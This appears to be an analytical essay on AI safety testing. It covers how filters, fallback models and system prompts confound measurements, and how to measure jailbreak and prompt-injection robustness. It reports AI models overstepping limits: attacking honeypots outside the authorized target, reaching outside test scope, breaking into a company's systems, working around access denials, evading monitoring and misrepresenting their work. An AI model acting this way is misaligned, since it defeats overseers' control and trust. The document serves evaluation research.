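Developers can collect much of this data in a single run by leaving the filters on but preventing them from acting. OpenAI ran one of Astra's tests this way, with its safeguards in what it calls "observation-only mode". In a hypothetical example, a tester sends 500 harmful requests in this mode. The model gives usable help with 50 of them, and the filters flag 35 of those 50. The harmful-completion rate is 10% for the model alone and would have been 3% with the filters active, because 15 harmful answers would have got through.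 The tester also learns which requests both layers missed. Two separate runs show this less clearly because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

This works well for single questions but much less well for longer tasks, where a block changes what happens next. When Auto-review blocks a command, it sends the agent a message about its decision. The agent may then give up, find a safer method or try again. If the command is flagged but still runs, the agent never faces that choice, so the tester needs a separate run with the safeguards active.

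### When another model answers

Fallback causes the most confusing errors, because the tester receives a complete, normal-looking answer from the wrong model. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which, like the later 5.2 versions, share the same weights, with stricter classifiers on Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its flagged cybersecurity requests went to that model, while Mythos scores far higher.

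Anthropic tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%) and Opus 4.8 in 22 (8.8%). A tester who ran Fable through the same test with fallback on would probably report a success rate near 9%. That figure would be roughly right for a customer of Fable, but it would greatly understate what someone who had stolen its weights could do.

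The result can also depend on whether the tester uses an app or the programming interface. In its own apps, Anthropic automatically sends flagged Fable requests to the latest Opus model and tells the user which model it used. In its main programming interface, it blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can turn fallback on. Two testers could therefore send the same questions to the same product and get different results for reasons unrelated to training.

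OpenAI had to deal with this when it compared Astra with Anthropic's models. For ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skills, the scores it lists under Fable come from Mythos. For a health test, it used answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's service refused in place of Fable 5.1, so the 58.1% score combines results from two models. It left Fable out of the life-science comparisons entirely. OpenAI discloses each of these choices in footnotes, but readers who look only at the table will assume that every number under "Fable" comes from the same system.

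Fallback can distort a safety score in either direction. Anthropic normally audits its models by scoring their behaviour in a large number of automated test conversations. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran part of this audit again with the deployed classifiers on. These classifiers could block a conversation or pass it to Opus 4.8. The combined system did worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including one for disallowed help with cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 behaves worse than Opus 5 on almost every measure in the audit, so each conversation passed to it went to a less well-behaved model.

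A made-up example shows how much can depend on what happens after a classifier flags a request. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier flags 200 of them. The new model gives harmful help with 2% of the 800 unflagged requests. It would do so with 5% of the flagged ones, while the older model does so with 10% of them.

- with the classifier off: 16 + 10 = 26 harmful answers, or 2.6%
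- with fallback to the older model: 16 + 20 = 36 harmful answers, or 3.6%
- with flagged requests blocked outright: 16 harmful answers, or 1.6%

Only the 2.6% figure describes the new model. If the older model were the more cautious of the two, fallback would instead make the new model look safer than it is. Leaving out the older model's answers gives 16 out of 800, or 2%, which is too low because the classifier has removed the requests that the new model handles worst. The tester has to send the flagged requests to the new model with the classifier off.

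Anthropic still considers the deployed system safer than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is much less capable and its harmful answers would be less useful to an attacker. That is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because, as Anthropic acknowledges, scores this low mostly measure a model's willingness to help, not how much harm the help could do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic switch off

OpenAI tests Astra without its production safeguards to see how it handles harmful content, how well it resists jailbreaks and whether it respects restrictions. In describing the content tests, OpenAI says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets the company's safety standard.

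Two of the restriction tests show how the model behaves when it is blocked. One starts just after Auto-review has denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other test, the workplace environment blocks the model, for example with an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. OpenAI also notes that many of its production controls would plausibly stop these workarounds, so the 19% is useful for judging Astra's training but probably overstates what customers would see.

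Other tests of Astra had protections on. The tests of how it treats users under 18 used the protections for that age group. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. Across 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. But Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training. Readers have to check the configuration of each test because it varies within the card.

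It is harder to tell from the system card for Opus 5 whether the classifiers were on during a particular test of harmful requests, because its general statement about safeguards is unclear. Anthropic says that, unless it specifies otherwise, all evaluations use the final model and "include safeguards". In its account of a cyber test, however, it says that production safety interventions are off "as elsewhere in this card". Its rerun of the behavioural audit with classifiers on also implies that the main audit ran without them. The confusion comes partly from the word "safeguards". In the passage with the general statement, Anthropic also describes the helpful-only model as a version with no safeguards, so the word seems to cover safety training as well as filters. "Include safeguards" could therefore mean only that the model had been through its safety training.

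The AI Security Institute's account of its tests of Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces in the card, is clearer. When the institute asked the model to help with AI safety research, it partially refused 11.1% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5 and 18.1% for the older Opus 4.7. The institute says these results come from the model itself, with no external classifiers present. This matters because Anthropic has given Fable 5 a classifier that looks for work on frontier AI development. On a product with such a classifier, some research tasks might stop for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

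### The ExploitGym honeypot

OpenAI's best-known result for Astra without its safeguards comes from a test built on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software vulnerabilities. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack on a practice target, and it proves success by retrieving a secret string, or "flag". For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI hid a second flag in the systems surrounding the test, outside the target that the model had permission to attack. Getting this flag was about as hard as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. The decoy is called a honeypot, and a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails at the assigned problem.

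The test would make little sense with the production filters on. The model is assigned to write attacks, so the filters would probably stop it long before it had any reason to try the decoy.

At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI has published several other figures for Sol:

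| Where OpenAI published it | How OpenAI describes the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Safety update, 1 September 2026 | "attempted to access" the decoys | 56% |
| System card, 3 September | "mounted a substantial attack" | 55.4% |
| Launch post | "went beyond the authorized target" | 48% |
| System card, revised test, 22 September | attempted to exploit the honeypot | 59.6% |
| System card, revised test, 22 September | succeeded in exploiting it | 53.0% |

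OpenAI doesn't explain why the figure in its launch post is lower. Most likely, the launch post figure counts successful attacks, while the system card figure counts attempts. In the revised test, 89% of Sol's attempts succeeded. If the same share succeeded in the original test, Sol would have exploited the honeypot in about 49% of runs, close to the 48.2% in the launch post's table. The two figures may also come from different reasoning settings. OpenAI notes in the post that its scores are the maximum at any effort, but on a test where lower is better, it may have reported the lowest score as the best result.

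Attempts are a better measure of training than successes, because success also depends on skill. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, attempted to exploit the honeypot in 19.7% of the revised runs and succeeded in 9.9%. Sol made attempts about three times as often as Luna but succeeded more than five times as often. Comparing successes would make Luna's training look better than it is, because Luna is less skilled at breaking in.

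OpenAI points out limits to Astra's result of zero. The test used only two planted services, in unusually difficult challenges. OpenAI says it built no training environments around honeypots to prepare for this test. Its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the test measures whether that training carries over. Both models also reasoned in writing about how the test worked. Astra mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also considered how the honeypot was built. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would elsewhere.

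The number of test runs limits how much can be concluded from finding no misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that runs millions of times could misbehave many times even if its rate were well below 1%.

### Containing the model during the test

A model tested without safeguards can do damage that they would have prevented. With a chatbot, the main danger is what the model writes. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the model found two previously unknown ones and used them in its attacks. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix the flaws, the test records are dangerous and need protection.

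An agent can also act outside the test. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this. An evaluation that switches those safeguards off therefore needs other barriers. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. When it later ran ExploitGym on Astra, it used a version that keeps the test environment offline and stops the model from installing new software during a run.

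OpenAI now also monitors everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including during evaluations, and the monitoring system can alert staff who can stop the work. A test "without production safeguards" may therefore still be monitored. The measurement can still be valid if the monitor intervenes only when the model threatens something real and lets it misbehave towards the practice targets. If staff stop a run, the tester should report it separately, because counting it as a failed attack would make the model look safer when it may have been stopped for doing something dangerous.

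The model shouldn't learn about the monitoring either, unless that is part of the test. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew it was being monitored. People supervising a test can also affect the result. When OpenAI's experts watched Astra search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, they could step in for safety and check its findings, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. Otherwise the result would have reflected their skill as well as Astra's.

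The safest option is to simulate everything the model can interact with. The AI Security Institute did this with Astra, in a test that OpenAI summarizes in the system card. The institute gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to each of Astra's actions, so Astra couldn't reach any real network or software. The institute was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

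Astra went outside the intended scope in this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission for certain actions, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated.

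Astra took the unauthorized shortcut 12% of the time in this test and never in the honeypot test, although both gave it a very hard cyber task. A zero on one test therefore establishes little. A small change to the instructions cut the rate by a factor of thirty, so a tester who rewrites them between the run with safeguards off and the run with safeguards on will not know which change caused the difference.

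Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nothing was real, the 12% would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. A model that is willing to attack simulated targets is therefore still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real ones for simulations. The institute was running further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicion affected its actions.

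Testers can measure how realistic a simulation is. OpenAI replayed past internal coding tasks with simulated tools, then asked a judge model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The institute asked the tested models themselves to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, and according to Anthropic, Opus 5 did so with 95% accuracy. When nobody asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. The institute says it is unclear whether models can act on such a suspicion without mentioning it, so a low rate of mentions doesn't show that a model believed it was in real use.

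## Separating safety instructions in the prompt from training

Any safety rules in the system prompt still apply after the filters and monitors are switched off. A tester who overlooks these rules may mistake their effect for that of training, because the model itself writes the refusal in both cases. No error message appears, and a log of why each response ended will show only that the model finished its answer.

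Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether its refusals come from the system prompt or from training. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the refusal policy in its system prompt. But xAI later trained a successor on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A model trained this way may cite a policy that isn't in its prompt.

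### The paired test

To separate the effect of safety instructions from that of training, a tester runs the same requests through the same weights with three different prompts and the filters off. One prompt is empty, one is the product's own, and one is a neutral text of about the same length with no safety content. The tester includes the neutral prompt because any long prompt might change how a model behaves, for example by making the conversation look like part of a commercial product.

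Suppose the model gives harmful help with 10% of requests with an empty prompt, 8% with the neutral prompt and 3% with the product's prompt. The product's prompt lowers the rate by 7 percentage points, but 2 of those come from having a long prompt at all, and the safety instructions account for the other 5. The 10% is the trained model's rate without instructions, so it is the figure to compare with a helpful-only model's rate.

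A stricter control uses the product's own prompt but replaces the safety lines with harmless text, which preserves the prompt's tone and tool descriptions. Outsiders can sometimes build this control, since xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products.

The tester also has to check that an empty prompt is actually empty. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company places a fixed safety prompt before every conversation in its API and appends the customer's system message to it. A tester who left the system message blank would therefore still be testing the model with safety instructions. Some services report how much text the model received, and a high total for a one-word request would reveal a hidden prompt. A low total does not rule one out, because the service may not count its own text.

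Answers vary from run to run, so the tester should send each request several times. The tester should also count both the harmful answers the prompt prevents and those it causes, because a prompt that leads to 20 fewer harmful answers may have prevented 20, or prevented 60 and caused 40. The test should include harmless requests too, to catch wrongful refusals.

### Astra's confirmation policy

OpenAI has published results with and without a safety instruction for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The models worked in realistic office software, such as email, project management and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The instruction was a confirmation policy, which sets out when the model must stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI gives users the policy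 by default. These are some of the rates of misaligned outcomes:

| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy lowers Sol's overall rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by only 0.4. Sol's biggest improvement is in unauthorized transactions, which the policy addresses directly. This suggests that the content of the instructions matters, not just the added length, but OpenAI reports no results from a neutral prompt that could confirm this.

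Astra had much less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The policy removes 57% of Sol's misaligned outcomes. If it had removed the same share of Astra's, the rate would have fallen to about 1.4%, not 3.0%. A likely explanation is that the policy and Astra's training prevent many of the same mistakes. OpenAI trains Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, and some of that caution may remain when the policy is absent. The remaining failures may be ones that a rule about asking permission can't prevent, such as when a model fails to detect private data in a file it is sharing.

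The small changes in Astra's rates may also be noise. OpenAI's table has no sample sizes or margins of error. If Sol's true rates were 18.8% and 8.0%, about 75 runs in each condition would typically be enough to make its improvement statistically significant. Detecting a difference as small as Astra's would take roughly 15,000 runs in each condition. The rise in data exfiltration from 4.3% to 4.5% is smaller still, so it's safer to say that the policy had no visible effect on that category than that it made Astra worse.

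As with the Auto-review results, comparing Astra with Sol can't show that safety training produced Astra's 3.4% rate without the policy. Astra is also more capable, and a model that understands ambiguous instructions better will make fewer accidental mistakes. Astra may also be more likely to recognise a test. In a separate simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, its reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of tasks, against 2.56% for Sol. Rates without the policy also vary within a generation. GPT-5.6 Terra, released alongside Sol, had misaligned outcomes in 13.5% of tasks. Isolating the effect of safety training would require comparing Astra with a matched version that lacked the relevant training.

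OpenAI's tests of deception use only half of the paired design, because they were all run without the standard developer prompt that OpenAI includes in its own products to discourage deception. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. The prompt can't have caused that difference, but without results from the same tests with the prompt, outsiders can't tell how much it reduces deception.

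### Claude with and without its product prompt

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 through its API, once with no system prompt and once with a nearly final version of the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic's real-time probes and offline monitoring were off in both cases. The single-turn tests used harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model played a user with a particular goal and set of tactics. The multi-turn result is the share of conversations in which Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout.

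| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn: harmless responses to harmful requests | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Single-turn: wrongful refusals | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Multi-turn: child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Multi-turn: suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Multi-turn: election integrity | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) |

On single requests, the failure rate fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, while wrongful refusals rose about fivefold from a very low level. The improvements in longer conversations were much larger, except on elections, where the score didn't change.

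The mental health results show why the prompt may help more in some areas than in others. Anthropic's policy experts found that Opus 5's answers about self-harm were often too long and sometimes speculated about diagnoses. The company added instructions to the prompt before release to fix this, so the prompt partly served to correct faults that training had left. Because Anthropic wrote those instructions after seeing how the model failed its tests, the claude.ai score may also be somewhat better than the model would get with the same prompt on unfamiliar conversations.

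The API and claude.ai results differ in more than the prompt. Opus 5 can reason before answering, a setting called "thinking". The claude.ai results include only responses with thinking on, while the API results combine both settings. Suppose that, without a prompt, Opus 5 gave harmless responses 97.5% of the time with thinking on and 95.1% with it off, for an average of 96.3%. The prompt would then account for only about 1 point of the 2.2-point difference in the table.

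The estimate of the prompt's effect is probably cleaner for Claude Fable 5, because both of its results probably come from tests with thinking on. In another part of the card, Anthropic used only that setting to test Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The prompt raised Fable's rate of harmless responses by about 1.6 points, from 96.94% to 98.51%. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, it raised Fable's score from 58% (±14 points) to 96% (±6 points), which is a very large effect for a prompt even with those margins of error.

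The prompt also changes which model looks safest. Anthropic tested four models on single harmful requests, both without a system prompt and on claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 5 came third without a system prompt, behind Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but first on claude.ai, with a score of 99.20%. The claude.ai ranking could easily mislead someone choosing a model for an application with its own prompt.

### Grok 4 and its refusal policy

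xAI relied heavily on the system prompt for Grok 4's safety. xAI says that including its basic refusal policy in the prompt "greatly reduces" the rate at which the model answers harmful requests, and that a warning about jailbreaks makes them much less likely to succeed. This implies that the company ran the model with and without the policy, but it published only one set of results, apparently for the version with the policy. Grok 4 answered 0% of plain harmful requests, both in the API and on the web. It also completed 14% of malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models that can use tools.

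xAI did not publish how often Grok 4 answers harmful requests without the policy in its prompt, and that rate is needed to measure what training contributes. The published results are consistent with a rate of 2%, which would mean that training accounts for most of the refusals, or with a rate of 60%, which would mean that the prompt does.

The 0% also covers only requests in English. xAI had translated the requests into several languages, but the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that an error had left the translations out of the results in earlier cards. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. xAI warns that these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, so they can't show whether Grok's training had become weaker.

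For honesty, xAI published results with and without an instruction in the prompt. It tested Grok 4 Fast on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to state things it doesn't believe. The deployed prompt had no instruction about honesty. Adding a few sentences that told the model to be truthful cut the rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering, but only from 63% to 54% when it didn't.

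This matters because xAI's criterion for deploying a system is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, according to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Grok 4 scored 43% with honesty instructions in its prompt. xAI says these instructions sharply reduced deception, so the model might have exceeded the limit without them. A company can meet a limit on the whole system by editing the prompt. That may be reasonable for its own product, but the result shouldn't count as evidence about the training.

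### When training teaches a model to use safety instructions

Training and prompts can also depend on each other. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, and a developer could train another model to follow whatever safety rules it finds in its prompt. Such a model might do little by itself when the prompt is empty. These harmful-completion rates are invented:

| | No safety instructions | With safety instructions |
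|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 95% | 60% |
| Model trained to use safety instructions | 90% | 5% |

The training alone lowers the rate by 5 points, and the instructions alone lower it by 35, because a helpful-only model follows instructions, including those to refuse. Together they lower it by 90 points. Of those, 50 appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. The Shapley value splits these 50 points equally, which would credit the training with 30 points in total, although a thief who ran the weights without the instructions would get help with 90% of harmful requests.

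In July 2025, Grok produced racist and Nazi material after a change to its system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) passed on Ian Bicking's argument that a small prompt change can't push other models into such behaviour, so the incident also suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI. xAI blamed its prompts, though not the ones Willison had first suspected. Both explanations could be true. Removing the lines xAI blamed from Grok's prompt would show whether they triggered the behaviour, and adding them to the prompts of other companies' models would show whether better training could have prevented it.

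Training a model to follow its system prompt more closely can also make it more likely to cooperate with misuse when the prompt encourages it. xAI measured the rate of cooperation under such prompts at 16% for Grok 4, 20% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for Grok 4.20, and describes the increase as a side effect of better instruction-following. With ordinary prompts, Grok 4.20's rate in tasks using tools was 18%, close to Grok 4's 16%. A tester who tried only empty and protective prompts would have missed most of the increase.

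When training and instructions work together, the tester should publish all four rates and describe the extra reduction as a joint effect. The tester should also test the trained model with a prompt that encourages misuse, since customers who write their own prompts may be careless or malicious. Each result should include the exact text of the prompt and the date, because a developer can change a prompt without retraining the model. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's prompt in late August 2025 and published them only later. A tester who compared Grok's refusals before and after that change without knowing about it could have mistaken the effect of the new instructions for better training.

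## Measuring how well the bare model withstands attack

With the filters off and the system prompt empty, a tester can send the model plainly worded harmful requests and count its refusals. That count measures what safety training contributes against people who ask once and give up. It overstates the contribution against people who reword a refused request and try again, as anyone seriously planning harm is likely to do.

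GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse under attack than on ordinary requests. It scored 0.943 for safety on the most severe requests in OpenAI's ordinary biology test, but it refused only 10.3% of jailbreaks seeking severe biological help. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the attacks' effect. Still, nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first.

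### Choosing the attacks and the budget

An attack test can use a fixed list of prompts or an attacker who adapts. A fixed list is easy to run and gives every model the same prompts, but developers can train on it, and nobody revises a prompt that fails. OpenAI's tests of Astra with its safeguards on show what a fixed list can miss. Neither known jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine. Testers found the exploit jailbreaks mentioned earlier only by searching for new techniques.

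An adaptive attacker, who may be a person or another model, reads each answer and changes approach. This matters most over several turns, because the attacker can build up to a request gradually. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) used an attacker model to test models with published weights, and it calls fixing multi-turn weaknesses essential to deploying such models safely.

The attacker's budget includes time, computing power and information as well as the number of attempts. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip, counting only the computation for Astra. OpenAI's attackers could often read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which customers can't see. Failing to find a jailbreak after a search like that is much stronger evidence that the model withstands attack than failing after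 an afternoon's work, so testers should always report the budget.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes the 63% over 100 attempts mentioned earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. These figures differ only because the number of attempts does, and the model is equally robust in every case.

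The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that every request is equally easy to get answered. *The Great Pretender* (2026) and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead give each request its own hidden probability of success. The second paper describes the spread of those probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

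The effect is large. In the three invented models below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances follow a beta distribution | A tenth have a 10% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
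| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 10% |

A tester who tried each request once could not tell these models apart. Even ten attempts barely separate the last two, which are 27 points apart after a thousand. Extrapolating from a small budget to a large one therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread. (The beta distribution here has parameters 0.1 and 9.9. With these values, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually breaks about a fifth of the requests that have held so far.)

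The simple formula does fit an attacker who picks a request at random each time and will accept an answer to any of them, but an attacker who needs the answer to one particular question may succeed quickly or never.

Attempts also affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed, while an attacker who repeats a failed idea will probably be refused again. Successes can come in clusters, because a universal jailbreak works unchanged on many requests. If one attacker finds such a jailbreak and uses it on 50 requests, the tester should treat the results as one discovery, not 50 independent ones, when calculating the margin of error.

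For these reasons, testers should publish the success rate as a curve over the budget. A single figure also hides how quickly attacks succeed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard measure counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the entire budget. It proposes a score that gives less credit to attacks that take more steps. That score is useful for ranking attacks, but it combines how often they succeed with how fast, while a curve shows them separately.

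The curve's label should also specify how successes are counted. The usual rate over ten attempts counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* counts it only if all ten do. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the first measure gives 99.9% and the second 0.1%. The first is suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who needs only one answer, and the second shows whether a jailbreak works reliably.

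### Grading the answers

A large attack test produces too many answers for people to read, so another model usually grades them, and its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and these errors are independent, 100 attempts at each request will produce at least one false success on about 63% of requests, even for a model that never gives harmful help.

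The grader can also affect which responses an attack produces. Many automated attacks stop when the grader reports a success, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a second evaluator then assesses responses that the first one helped to determine. If the reported success was false, the attack stopped too early and might have gone on to find a real one. The tester should have a person or a stricter grader confirm each success, and resume the attack if the success was false.

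Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones:

- older model, truly harmful 40% of the time: 0.9 × 40% + 0.03 × 60% = 37.8% reported
- newer model, truly harmful 2% of the time: 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7% reported

The true rate fell by a factor of 20, but the reported rate fell by a factor of only 8, and more than 60% of the newer model's reported failures are false.

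Graders also have to decide how helpful an answer must be to count as harmful. A jailbreak may get an answer while making the model worse at the task. When its outside testers find a jailbreak, OpenAI therefore checks first how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak allows and then how much ability the model loses under it.

### Astra's results on jailbreaks

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model without production safeguards. For the fixed test, attacker models wrote prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. One attacker was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. The table shows how often three of the tested models refused to give unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

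| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

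Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. GPT-Red's history shows why this matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. The company then trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that GPT-Red had written, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist prompt injection in general or only the kind GPT-Red writes, and testing it with more GPT-Red attacks can't show which.

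OpenAI combines the two halves into one score, but that score still sets a minimum for how well Astra did on the held-out half. In high-risk biology, Astra failed on 2.7% of all the prompts, so even if every failure was in the held-out half, it refused at least 94.6% of that half. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives at least 83%. Familiarity with the training attackers therefore can't explain most of Astra's success, although the held-out attacker may have attacked in some of the same ways.

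The width of the intervals suggests that each category had roughly 350 to 400 prompts. The intervals show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar prompts, but not how much it might change with a more skilful attacker. Astra's 4-point lead over Luna in cybersecurity could be due to chance, since their intervals overlap. Because both models received the same prompts, OpenAI could test this more precisely by counting the prompts on which only one model failed.

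In a second test, the attackers could respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming and says they were held out and "quite different" from the ones used in training. OpenAI plots the worst-case result against the number of attempts the attacker gets, so the model succeeds at *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which is more convincing evidence of general robustness than its score on fixed prompts.

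### Attacks built against older models

Sol's low scores on the fixed prompts exaggerate how much worse it is than Astra. OpenAI says it expected low scores from Sol and GPT-5.5 because it had designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. Suppose two models each fall for a tenth of all candidate attacks, but not the same tenth. If the tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%, even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts, but it is unclear how much of Astra's lead comes from selection.

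*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of attack success rates. A tester can make the comparison fairer by giving the same attackers the same budget and having them start afresh on each model. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study did something similar by assigning each crowdworker a model at random.

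A check that takes less effort is to test each model against attacks developed on the other. If attacks developed on the old model work 5% of the time on the new one, while attacks developed on the new model work 60% of the time on the old one, the new model is probably more robust. If both rates are 5%, there is no sign of improvement, and testing only the old model's attacks on the new model would have been misleading.

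Comparing Astra with Luna avoids much of this bias, because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat models older than either. Astra's 23.5-point lead over Luna in high-risk biology is therefore easier to interpret than its 91.5-point lead over Sol. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since Astra is larger and more capable than Luna.

Sol's poor results also show that the prompts can still get harmful answers. In the Constitutional Classifiers study, by contrast, the attackers' questions rarely got harmful answers even from the helpful-only model. About 94% of the high-risk biology prompts worked on Sol, so weak prompts can't be the main reason for Astra's high score there. In cybersecurity only 41% worked, and some of the rest may be too garbled to get harmful help from any model. Running them on a helpful-only model would show how many are.

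### Prompt injection, with safeguards on

Astra's results on prompt injection also depend on the attacker. In OpenAI's automated tests with GPT-Red, resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But OpenAI had trained Astra with the same general approach, using an automated attacker.

Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks selected from its red-teaming arenas in early 2026. They covered coding, tool use and computer use, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments. The 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol reported earlier are Gray Swan's estimates of the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours that the attacks tried to cause. If the attempts were independent and every behaviour equally hard to cause, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. Some behaviours are probably easier to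 cause than others, in which case the average rates per attempt are higher.

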